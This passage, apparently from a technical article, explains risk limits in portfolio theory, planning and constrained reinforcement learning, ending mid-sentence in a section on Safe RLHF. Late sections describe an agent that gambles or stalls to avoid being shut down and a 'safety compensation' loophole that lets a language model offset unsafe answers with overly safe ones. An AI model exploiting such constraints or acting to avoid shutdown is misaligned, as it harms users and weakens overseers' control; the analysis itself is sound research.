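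If $\alpha = 0$, the trader has to stay above the floor whatever happens, which Basak and Shapiro call portfolio insurance. If $\alpha = 1$, there is no limit.

### The price of money in a crash

In finance, a branch is called a state, one possible outcome for the whole market. Basak and Shapiro assume that the trader can, in effect, buy a contract that pays \$1 in any chosen state and nothing otherwise. The state price $\xi$ is the cost of that contract divided by the probability of the state. If a crash has a 2.5% chance and a contract that pays \$1 in the crash costs 10 cents today, then $\xi = 0.10/0.025 = 4$. State prices are highest when output and share prices are low, because money is scarce then.

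The trader chooses how much wealth to have in each state, subject to what it all costs:

$$\max_W\; \mathbb{E}[u(W)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi W] \le W_0, \qquad \mathbb{P}(W \ge F) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting wealth and $u$ is the trader's utility, which rises with wealth but by less for each extra dollar. When the limit has any effect, the solution has three regions:

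$$W = \begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi < \underline{\xi} \quad \text{(good states)}\\ F & \text{if } \underline{\xi} \le \xi < \bar{\xi} \quad \text{(middling states)}\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi \ge \bar{\xi} \quad \text{(worst states).}\end{cases}$$

The function $I$ is the inverse of $u'$, so $I(y\xi)$ is the wealth at which one more dollar is worth exactly its price. The multiplier $y$ makes the plan cost exactly the starting wealth. In good states the trader behaves as if there were no limit, and in intermediate states buys just enough protection to reach the floor. In the worst states the trader buys no extra protection. The boundary $\bar{\xi}$ is set so that the states beyond it have a total probability of exactly $\alpha$.

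In one of Basak and Shapiro's examples, a trader with logarithmic utility must have at least a 99% chance of ending the year with 90% or more of the starting wealth. Their formulas give a 28% chance of falling below that floor without the limit. Under the limit, the trader's final wealth stays at 90% of the starting amount across the intermediate outcomes, then drops to 40% where the worst 1% of outcomes begins. A trader with no limit would still have 45% at that point.

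### Four crises and a 5% limit

To see how the trader picks the states to abandon, suppose the trader has \$100,000, the interest rate is zero and the floor is \$80,000. Besides normal times, there are four possible crises, each with a probability of 2.5%. With logarithmic utility and no loss-probability limit, the trader spends a share of wealth on each state equal to its probability, or \$2,500 on each crisis. That amount buys less wealth in a more expensive state.

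| State | Probability | Price of \$1 in that state | Wealth, no limit | Cost of raising it to the floor | Wealth, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 90% | 75¢ | \$120,000 | – | \$117,500 |
| Crisis A | 2.5% | 3.75¢ | \$66,700 | \$500 | \$80,000 |
| Crisis B | 2.5% | 5¢ | \$50,000 | \$1,500 | \$80,000 |
| Crisis C | 2.5% | 6.25¢ | \$40,000 | \$2,500 | \$39,200 |
| Crisis D | 2.5% | 10¢ | \$25,000 | \$5,500 | \$24,500 |

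The trader starts with a 10% chance of ending below the floor and has to cut it to 5%. Each uninsured crisis uses 2.5 percentage points of the safety budget, so the trader can leave two uninsured. Choosing C and D saves the most money. Protection in A and B costs an extra \$2,000, and the trader pays for it by holding about 2% less everywhere else, including in C and D. As a result, C and D, the two worst outcomes, are worse than they would be with no limit.

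The choice of C and D doesn't depend on how much the trader fears losses. Suppose a plan pays \$80,000 in C and only \$40,000 in B. Swapping the two amounts leaves every probability unchanged, so a trader who cares only about amounts and their probabilities is equally satisfied and the plan still meets the limit. But the swap saves \$500, because the larger amount now falls in the cheaper state. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove a general version of this argument for any goal and any limit that depend only on the probabilities of the final amounts. *Optimal investment under partial information and robust VaR-type constraint* (2022) gives a numerical example in which the boundary of the uninsured states is 1.91 for two traders who differ in risk aversion.

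The trader does not insure the states where meeting the floor costs most, which need not be the states with the worst outcomes. In *Relative portfolio optimization via a value at risk based constraint* (2025), the floor depends on a competitor's wealth, which falls in a crash. The floor is then cheap to meet, so the trader meets it. With a fixed floor, the expensive states are those in which other people are also losing money, so the limit concentrates the trader's large losses in the periods when a regulator would least want them.

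### How much worse the worst losses become

Basak and Shapiro prove that, for a standard family of utility functions and state prices, the expected size of extreme losses is at least as high under the limit as without it. In the scenarios they calculated, losses in the uninsured states were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. An investor might accept that in return for cutting the chance of ending below the floor from 28% to 1%. But the limit doesn't help a regulator who wants to prevent collapses in a crash, because it makes losses in a crash slightly larger.

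The limit also changes how the trader invests before the end date. If the market falls far enough that the trader could end up either at the floor or far below it, the trader buys more shares in the hope of a recovery. In the one-year example, Basak and Shapiro's formula implies that halfway through the year the fraction of wealth in stocks can reach about 1.75 times what it would be without a limit. In their model of a whole market that includes such traders, this extra buying makes share prices more volatile in downturns. They suggest, as an interpretation and not a test of the model, that it may help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, if those firms relied on VaR, as was reported.

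### Limiting the expected loss

The flaw that Basak and Shapiro identify is blindness to the size of harm. Once wealth is below the floor, a further loss uses no more of the safety budget. They propose a limit on expected losses instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(F-W)^{+}\big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $(F-W)^{+}$ is the shortfall below the floor, or zero if there is none. Weighting by $\xi$ turns the shortfall into its value today. Every additional dollar of loss now counts.

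The solution again has three regions, but the trader partly insures the worst states and has at least as much wealth in them as a trader with no limit. The trader also never invests a larger share in stocks than a trader with no limit would, and so no longer gambles in a falling market.

In the example with four crises, the shortfalls under the 5% VaR limit are worth about \$8,100 today, so a cap of \$8,000 on expected losses is about as strict in total. Reaching the floor in all four crises would cost \$20,000, so the trader must spend at least \$12,000 on them. A trader with logarithmic utility spends \$3,000 on each and ends with \$80,000 in A, \$60,000 in B, \$48,000 in C and \$30,000 in D. Wealth in normal times is \$117,300, almost the same as under the VaR limit. Under the new limit, the trader moves money from B to C and D. The chance of ending below the floor is 7.5%, above the 5%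 that the VaR limit allowed.

Basak and Shapiro report that, in many realistic cases, losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under a VaR limit as under a limit on expected losses. Much of that gap arises because some of the caps they compare are far stricter than others. The highest ratio in their results is 16, for a trader with low risk aversion, a one-year horizon, a 5% VaR limit and an expected-loss cap of 0.5% of starting wealth. By their formulas, the VaR trader's total shortfall in that case is worth about 7.5% of starting wealth, 15 times the cap. The fairest comparisons are those in which the two totals are similar, as in these cases with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon:

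| VaR limit | Value of all shortfalls under the VaR limit | Cap on expected losses | Losses in the abandoned states, VaR relative to expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% of wealth | 0.5% | 1.96 times |
| 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.57 times |
| 5% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.31 times |

Even on these terms, the VaR limit clearly produces larger losses in the worst states.

Like any expected-cost constraint, a limit on expected losses still lets the trader move losses between states. In the four-crisis example, the trader could spend the same \$12,000 on reaching the floor in A, B and C, and have nothing left in D. This plan leaves wealth in normal times unchanged and also has shortfalls worth exactly \$8,000, while its average final wealth is \$550 higher. The limit allows it, and the trader avoids it only because logarithmic utility treats total ruin as infinitely bad. A designer who cares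 about what happens in D needs to add a separate limit for that state.

### Bankruptcy, missing markets and sudden jumps

Basak and Shapiro's trader bears the full loss and can insure against any state separately. Their model leaves out the market imperfections and the harm to others that lead regulators to set limits. A trader who faced heavy bankruptcy costs would have more reason to insure against the worst states. Limited liability has the opposite effect, since the owners of a failed firm don't pay for losses beyond what they invested. In *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020), a firm under a limit raises its wealth in most middling states but still ends with nothing in the worst ones.

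Economists call a market complete when a trader can insure any state separately, as assumed here. Real traders often can't, which makes it harder to leave only the most expensive states uninsured. But a trader can use options to approximate the three-region plan, buying protection against moderate falls and selling protection against severe ones.

Prices in Basak and Shapiro's model also move continuously, whereas real markets sometimes jump. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, add sudden falls in share prices and an option that insures against them. They conclude that jump risk moves the trader towards full insurance and so eases the problem of large losses. Partway through the year, the trader does have more wealth than a trader without the limit across a wider range of bad states.

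The trader still leaves year-end states with a total probability of 1% uninsured, and pays more to insure the rest. Without a premium for jump risk, wealth in the uninsured states is about 11% lower than it would be with no limit. When investors price a jump as if it were twice as likely as it is, the gap grows to about 25%. In that case, wealth drops from 90% of the starting amount to about 12% at the boundary between insured and uninsured states.

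Jumps can also make a trader break the limit by mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out that a plan based on a model without jumps leaves too many outcomes uninsured. If investors price jumps as 1.5 times as likely as they are, the formulas give such a plan a 4.5% chance of ending below the floor instead of 1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that neglected jump risk may explain why some institutions exceeded their limits in the financial crisis.

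### Checking the limit again during trading

Basak and Shapiro's trader is tested against the VaR limit only once, at the end. In the most important reply, *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) argue that firms in practice recalculate VaR as they trade, which makes it a recursive constraint. In their model, a trader under a recalculated limit always takes less risk than one without a limit and is less likely to suffer an extreme loss.

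Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, show how such a limit works. At every moment, a risk manager estimates the possible loss over a short window $\Delta$, assuming that the trader's position stays fixed. If the stock earns no more on average than cash and interest is zero, a VaR limit of $R$ becomes a cap on the amount $\Pi$ invested in the stock:

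$$|\Pi| \le \frac{R}{\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the stock's volatility. With a \$10,000 limit at 1% over ten trading days and a volatility of 25% a year, the trader can hold at most about \$86,000 of the stock. The cap stays the same after a fall in the market, so the trader can't make the large bets that the three-region plan may require.

How often the limit is checked seems to matter. Basak and Shapiro state that their solution keeps its structure when the VaR limit applies repeatedly, perhaps because the trader can still adjust the portfolio freely between checks. But the thesis *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* finds that even one additional check midway reduces extreme risk-taking, and that expected-loss limits do this better than VaR limits.

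Traders can use options to get around a risk limit even when it is checked continuously. Armstrong and colleagues consider a trader with limited liability who can buy any derivative, a contract whose payoff depends on the stock price. The trader picks one that almost always pays a little but very rarely loses an enormous amount, a loss so rare that it barely affects the risk measure. If the market moves and the position approaches the limit, the trader replaces it with another that again looks safe. Building the same payoff from shares would require huge positions in a falling market, which the cap forbids.

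### From value-at-risk to expected shortfall

Regulators have also moved towards measures that account for the size of losses. The *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. The Committee said that VaR was used largely because of precedent and missed the risk of extreme price movements, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements*. The change has been slow, and the European Union was still finalizing its version of the wider reform in December 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

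Expected shortfall notices the size of a loss, but it averages rare disasters with ordinary outcomes. Suppose a crash has a probability of 0.1%, and a trader can sell a promise to pay \$1 million in that crash for \$25,000. The trader usually gains \$25,000 and in the crash loses \$975,000. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the crash and a much larger share of ordinary gains, so their average is

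$$\frac{0.1\% \times (-975{,}000) + 4.9\% \times 25{,}000}{5\%} = 5{,}000 .$$

By this measure the position has no risk, because even the worst 5% of outcomes show an average gain of \$5,000. Selling a thousand such promises multiplies the possible loss by a thousand, but it multiplies the average gain by the same amount, so the trader never reaches the limit. Basak and Shapiro's cap would stop the trader, because it counts shortfalls without subtracting gains from them.

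In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2019) prove that this loophole exists in a complete market if and only if some states have a state price of at least $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of outcomes that the measure averages. For $p = 5\%$, the threshold is 20. The state price is 25 in the crash example but at most 4 in the four crises, so an expected-shortfall limit would work there. In the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices, state prices have no upper bound, so the loophole always exists.

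Armstrong and Brigo tested whether the loophole exists in real markets, using prices of options on the S&P 500 share index for five days in February 2014 and two models of how the index might move. Under both models, they found portfolios on every day that cost nothing, could make a profit and showed no risk, even when the risk measure averaged only the worst 0.4% of outcomes. The result depends heavily on the model. If returns are normally distributed, the loophole requires unrealistically high returns for the risk involved. The test also shows only that such portfolios were available, not that traders bought them.

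Their remedy is to limit a measure of harm that grows faster than the loss, for example with its square, and that gains don't offset. They prove that such a limit works in markets with a finite number of assets and no opportunity for a riskless profit. If harm grows with the square of the loss, selling a thousand promises instead of one in the crash example would multiply the measured harm by a million.

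## Planners that carry their remaining budget or risk level from step to step

A planner that applies a new 2% limit each time it replans does not keep its total risk to 2%. If it replans 50 times and takes the full 2% each time, the probability that it fails at some point is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. To prevent this, the planner has to carry its remaining budget from one step to the next. Researchers have proposed several quantities for the planner to track, which differ in whether one branch can use risk that another leaves unused.

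### Budgets that reset

Resetting the risk budget is easy to overlook in vehicles, because they replan constantly. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies planners that look $N$ steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of collision over 1,000 steps and the planner looks ten steps ahead. Each plan's proportional share would be 0.01%. But the planner may assign that whole share to the first step and schedule nine safe steps after it. The vehicle carries out the risky step and then makes a new plan with a new share, so it never reaches the safe steps. The risks of the 1,000 steps can add up to 10%, ten times the limit. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a planner takes on $N$ times the risk it should.

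Their remedy is a running budget $\rho_k$, which falls by the estimated risk of each step the vehicle takes and may also rise by a small fixed amount $\delta$ per step:

$$\rho_{k+1} = \rho_k - (\text{risk of step } k) + \delta .$$

The probability of a collision within the first $T$ steps is then at most $\rho_0 + \delta T$, by Boole's inequality. Like the cave rover's limit $d(h)$, this budget falls by the estimated risk, whether or not anything goes wrong.

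The planner's risk budget grows by $\delta$ at every step, and any unused risk carries over. With $\delta = 0.001\%$, a truck that drives 2,000 steps on an empty road without using any risk accumulates 2%, and the rule lets it use all of that on a single overtaking maneuver. The overall bound still holds, but the danger falls on whoever is next to the truck during the maneuver. Capping the accumulated budget would prevent this without weakening the bound.

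### Subtracting the harm that has occurred

A planner can also keep track of actual harm. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, point out that policies for ordinary CMDPs usually choose actions from the current state alone, so a robot that has used up its budget acts just like one that has used none. They add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state:

$$z_0 = D, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma} .$$

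Here $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the harm at step $t$, and the division by $\gamma$ adjusts for discounting, as in the cave rover's limit. If $z_t$ falls below zero, an infinite penalty replaces the usual reward. Any policy that avoids the penalty stays within the budget with probability one. Because the constraint is now part of the environment, a designer can use almost any standard learning algorithm. If training starts from many different budgets, a single policy works for all of them.

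Each run here has only its own budget, so one branch can't use another's. Like Haviv's limit on every path, this rule suits harm that builds up in small amounts but not a one-off failure such as a crash.

The actual remainder also can't simply replace an expected-cost constraint. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, build a planner that rules out every action whose lowest possible future cost exceeds the remaining budget. They explain that tracking the exact remainder works when outcomes are deterministic but fails when they are random. The same problem occurs in Ganguly and Ghosh's two-state example, where the planner uses up the slack in the good state that it needed to offset the bad one. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when they limit expected cost under uncertainty.

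### Assigning an expected budget to each next state

Another approach lets the optimizer decide how much expected harm to allow in each state that might come next. Piunovskiy and Mao used this idea for CMDPs in 2000, and Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, built a model around it that they call a budgeted MDP. Let $V_t(s,b)$ be the highest expected reward from state $s$ with $t$ steps to go and an expected budget of $b$. Without discounting,

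$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a,\,b'}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}\big(s',b'(s')\big)\Big\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,b'(s') \le b .$$

The planner chooses a new budget $b'(s')$ for every possible next state, as in Chow and Pavone's treatment of the lottery, and only the average of these budgets has to stay within the remaining budget.

With randomization, $V_t$ is concave in the budget, so the planner can find the best split greedily. It ranks every possible increase in a next state's budget by the reward added per unit of budget, then works down the list until the budget runs out. Boutilier and Lu call this ratio "bang-per-buck". The ratio is the shadow price of risk at that point, and the probability of the next state again cancels out of it.

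An example compares this approach with one that uses the actual remaining budget. A delivery robot can save time by taking a noisy shortcut past a hospital, and the designer sets a budget of 2 shortcuts a night. On ordinary nights (probability 0.9), the robot has use for at most 2 shortcuts, each worth 2.5. On busy nights, it has use for 20, each worth 5.

| What the planner carries | Shortcuts, ordinary night | Shortcuts, busy night | Average shortcuts | Average reward |
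|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget left after actual harm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Expected budget set separately for each kind of night | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Boutilier and Lu's method gives the busy night the whole budget because a shortcut is worth twice as much then. Carrying the budget forward prevents a reset, and the robot never has a reason to depart from its plan, but the patients hear twenty shortcuts on one night in ten. If the budget limited wear on the robot's tires instead of noise, this would be the better plan. Boutilier and Lu designed their method for online advertising, where the budget is money and the planner decides how much to spend on each user. They say that a limit on the average suits a policy that runs many times, when budget can move freely between runs, and that their model can also handle strict limits.

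Because the method solves the problem for every budget at once, the designer can see how much value a stricter limit would sacrifice before choosing one. In the hospital example, the first 2 units of average budget are worth 5 each, the next 1.8 are worth 2.5 each, and any more are worth nothing. Computing the whole curve can take a lot of computation, however, because without randomization the number of budget levels that matter can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions, two possible next states for each and ten steps, the bound is about 60 million levels for a single state, so Boutilier and Lu also develop approximations.

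*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extends budgeted MDPs to problems where the program has to learn how the world works, and tests the method on simulated driving and spoken dialogue. The designer can change the budget of a trained policy while it runs. The policy chooses an action and a single budget for the next step, which is the same whatever state comes next. This would seem to stop the optimizer from favoring busy nights, because the robot would have the same budget on both kinds of night and could take 2 shortcuts on each, as in the first row of the table.

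But the policy can also choose its budget at random, and it earns more reward by doing so. Before it knows whether the night will be ordinary or busy, it can choose a budget of 20 with a probability of about 53% and a budget of zero otherwise. With a budget of 20, it takes 2 shortcuts on an ordinary night and 20 on a busy one, an average of 3.8, so the average across both budgets is still 2. The average reward is about 7.6, between the two rows of the table. On roughly half of the busy nights, the patients again hear 20 shortcuts. Giving every next state the same budget therefore doesn't prevent a lopsided allocation unless the designer also prevents the policy from choosing its budget at random.

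Carrara and colleagues also prove that repeating the usual calculation is not generally guaranteed to converge on a single answer, although it did in their experiments.

### Letting a fraction of runs exceed the budget

Between a limit on every run and a limit on the average lies a chance constraint on accumulated harm. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, published in September 2026, sets a budget $d$ for each run and lets at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs exceed it:

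$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big) \le \delta .$$

Whether a run exceeds its budget depends on its whole history, but the remaining budget summarizes everything in that history that matters for this purpose. Let $q_h(s,b)$ be the probability that a run in state $s$ at step $h$, with $b$ left, will end over budget. For a policy that takes action $a$ there,

$$q_h(s,b) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_{h+1}\big(s',\,b-w_h(s,a)\big),$$

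where $w_h(s,a)$ is the discounted harm of the action. At the last step $H$, $q_H$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, the method rounds the starting budget down and every charge up. These errors can only make a policy look more dangerous than it is, though they may exclude a policy whose total harm often falls just under the limit.

A test on a simulated power grid compares the method with an indirect way of enforcing the same limit. A battery charges, discharges or stays idle, and at most 15% of runs may exceed a threshold for overloaded lines. The indirect method keeps the average overload below 15% of the threshold. This guarantees the limit, because the average would be higher if more than 15% of runs exceeded the threshold, but it also excludes many acceptable policies. The best policy under the direct limit earns 4.464, 0.2% more than the 4.455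 earned by the best mixture under the indirect one. The methods differ more in how much data they need. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the direct method found the best policy in all 60 trials, while the indirect one returned no policy even with 10,000. These results assume a solver that can handle the remaining optimization, which may be slow on large problems.

The optimizer can still choose which runs go over budget. Like the trader who leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, it has no reason to limit the harm in those runs, because further harm doesn't change the calculation once a run is over budget. If the hospital's limit were "at most 2 shortcuts on at least 90% of nights", the robot would take 2 on every ordinary night and 20 on every busy one. That earns 14.5, more than either plan in the table, and nearly doubles the average noise.

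### A risk level for the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, accounts for the size of harm. For rewards, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so a higher value is better. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is the average of the worse half.

CVaR is hard to plan for because whether an outcome belongs to the worst fraction depends on what happens in the other branches. A known formula breaks it down by branch. If branch $i$ has probability $p_i$ and $Z$ is the total reward, then

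$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\zeta}\sum_i \zeta_i\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_i/p_i}(Z\mid i), \qquad \sum_i\zeta_i = 1,\quad 0 \le \alpha\zeta_i\le p_i .$$

One can picture an adversary who replaces the true probabilities $p_i$ with weights $\zeta_i$ to make the result as bad as possible. The new risk level in branch $i$, $\alpha\zeta_i/p_i$, is the share of that branch's outcomes that fall in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all outcomes. At level 1, all of them do, so the branch is evaluated by its ordinary average.

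In 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone turned this formula into a planning method. The planner carries the current risk level as part of the state, the adversary assigns a new level to each next state, and the planner picks the best action for that level. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover them with a fine grid. The method was also supposed to produce the best policy for every starting level at once, and many later papers built on it.

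*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the decomposition can fail, however fine the grid of risk levels. In its counterexample, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the process enters state $A$ or state $B$ with equal probability. $B$ pays 10. In $A$, the policy can take either 0 for certain or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

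If the policy takes the certain 0, the worse half of runs are those that enter $A$, and their average is 0. If it gambles, the worse half consists of the losses, which are 20% of all runs, and another 30% from $B$:

$$\frac{0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times 10}{0.5} = -14 .$$

The certain 0 is therefore the right choice, and the true optimum is 0. The planning method reports 4.

The error arises because the planner chooses its action after the adversary sets the weights. The adversary would put all the weight on $A$ against a policy that always takes the certain 0. In the planning method, this would raise the risk level in $A$ to 1, where the gamble is valued at its average of 40, and the planner would respond by gambling. The adversary does best by stopping at a weight of 0.6, where both actions give $0.6\times 0 + 0.4\times 10 = 4$. But the adversary is only a device for calculating an average.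 In a real run, the policy takes one action in $A$, and that action determines the worse half of its outcomes. If the method breaks the tie in favor of the gamble, it returns a plan with a reported value of 4 and a true value of −14.

The method replaces "choose a policy, then minimize over the weights" with "choose the weights, then maximize over policies", which can only give an equal or higher value. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) similarly proves that, for each policy that depends on the risk level, the calculated value is never below the true CVaR. Any error therefore makes a plan look safer than it is. Hau and colleagues report that this error affects published algorithms and applications, including motion planning for automated vehicles.

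The formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. For other policies, a designer can estimate the CVaR directly from simulated runs. A similar decomposition works for planning under value-at-risk, where the planner, not an adversary, gives each branch a permitted probability of a bad outcome, subject to a limit on the average. The planner maximizes over both its actions and these probabilities, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter and the calculation is exact. However, this also means that the optimizer is again dividing a safety budget among branches.

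Godbout and Durand also prove that some problems have no single policy that is best for every starting level. They use another small problem from Hau and colleagues, with three actions in one state. The best action is $a_2$ for starting levels below 0.375, $a_3$ from there to 0.6875, and $a_1$ above that. Under the best policy for each starting level, the planner carries the following level into that state.

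| Starting level | Level on reaching the state | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | $a_2$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $a_3$ |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | $a_1$ |

A policy given only the state and a level of 0.5 can't determine which action is right. No improvement to the algorithm can fix this, because the carried level lacks information that the decision requires. The proof covers deterministic policies. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each target level.

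Hau and colleagues note that planners can avoid the problem by carrying the reward accumulated so far. These planners use a different formula for CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_z\Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(z-Z)^+$ is the shortfall below a threshold $z$. For each threshold, the planner finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below it, then keeps the best combination. No adversary is involved. The drawback is that accumulated reward can take a much wider range of values than a risk level, which makes the calculation slower.

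### When the budget is nearly gone

A policy that carries a budget can act differently as the budget runs low. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that have to stop when a resource runs out. Each reward adds to the resource and each loss reduces it, but the resource can't fall below zero, so the agent never experiences the part of a loss that exceeds what is left.

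In one example, an AI assistant depends on a user's goodwill. A satisfied user is worth 10 units of goodwill, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. If goodwill reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. With 10 units left and one answer to go, the assistant can lose at most 10.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average the agent experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
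| Vague question | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

When its goodwill budget is low and few answers remain, the agent picks the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. When the budget is equally low but many answers remain, it asks vague questions to keep the conversation going, because it would lose all its later rewards if the conversation ended early. When it has plenty of goodwill, it gives the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these three results for an agent that plans perfectly and knows all the probabilities.

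Goodwill isn't a safety budget, but a designer who shuts an agent down when its safety budget runs out creates a similar incentive if the shutdown also ends the agent's penalties. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent would still lose only 10 if a very dissatisfied user counted as −1,000 instead of −100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that rewarding outcomes that only a safe action can produce does work. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes the vague question the best choice. This removes the risk of the worst outcome, but the user no longer gets the moderate answer, which is worth six units more on average than the vague question.

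Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a coin game on five language models available in 2025. The player starts with \$1 and each round either takes a certain \$1 or gambles, with equal chances of winning or losing \$10. The game ends early if the money runs out. When the game lasted ten rounds, all five models began by taking the dollar. When it lasted three, the two models not trained to reason at length before answering still took the dollar, while the three that were chose the gamble, unless the instructions told them to think only briefly. Gambling first is the correct answer to the question as posed, since the expected final amount is \$6.88, compared with \$6.50 for taking the dollar first. They present the test as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. It suggests that a more capable agent is more likely to notice when a limit on losses makes gambling worthwhile.

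Sauté RL has a related weakness in practice. A computer can't work with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one, which applies at every step after the budget runs out. Because this penalty is the same whatever the policy does from then on, it doesn't discourage a policy that has gone slightly over budget from going far over. The total penalty is also smallest when the policy goes over budget late in a run, because few steps remain. Making the penalty grow with the size of the excess would encourage the policy to limit how far over it goes.

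Huang and colleagues prepare for the budget running out by setting aside enough in advance to cover the risk of an emergency stop. Each step uses budget for its own collision risk and for the risk of an emergency stop from the position it leads to. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle brakes. They ran the planner on a full-size autonomous truck. The guarantee relies on a definition of safety under which a stopped vehicle can't be in a collision, so if another driver hits a truck that has stopped in a traffic lane, that crash doesn't count against the budget.

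## Language models trained to be harmless on average

Developers can't foresee every prompt a language model will receive, so the model needs a policy that covers all of them. Each prompt is a branch, and a harmful answer is the failure. One widely studied training method limits harm on average over prompts, as a CMDP does. Its measure of harm can fall below zero, so a very safe answer to one user adds to the budget for harmful answers to others.

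### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A single score mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had workers rank answers separately for each. The workers also marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise.

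From these judgments, Dai and colleagues trained two scoring models. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward $R(x,y)$ measures helpfulness and the cost $C(x,y)$ measures harm. A cost above zero means that the answer is unsafe, and a cost below zero means that it is safe. Part of the training treats the cost as log-odds:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}} .$$

On this reading, a cost of 5 means a 99.3% probability that the answer is unsafe, and a cost of −10 means a probability of about 0.005%.

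Dai and colleagues first state the goal as $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(x,y)] + d \le 0 ,$$

where raising the setting $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training rewards the model for $R - \lambda C$ and, as in the Mars landing plan, raises or lowers a single multiplier $\lambda$ for all prompts until the average cost meets the limit.

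The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, according to human labels. After three rounds of training with the method, the figure was 2.45%. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A limit on average cost can also permit a great deal of harm. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" and give an example with two prompts, where one answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

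If unsafe answers cost $a$ on average and safe ones cost $-b$, the limit allows a share $u$ of unsafe answers as long as

$$u\,a - (1-u)\,b \le 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \le \frac{b}{a+b} .$$

With Peng and colleagues' numbers, up to two thirds of the answers could be unsafe. Tightening the limit on the average to −5 would lower that maximum to one third.

In the lottery and the cave, a branch could pass on only the budget it left unused, because harm could not fall below zero. Here costs can be negative, so a branch can create new budget by making a safe answer even safer. Suppose half of all users ask about baking and half ask for something dangerous. An ordinary baking answer has a cost of −4 and a reward of 5, while one padded with warnings has a cost of −10 and a reward of 4.8. Refusing the dangerous request has a cost of −6 and a reward of 0, while giving full instructions has a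 cost of 5 and a reward of 8.

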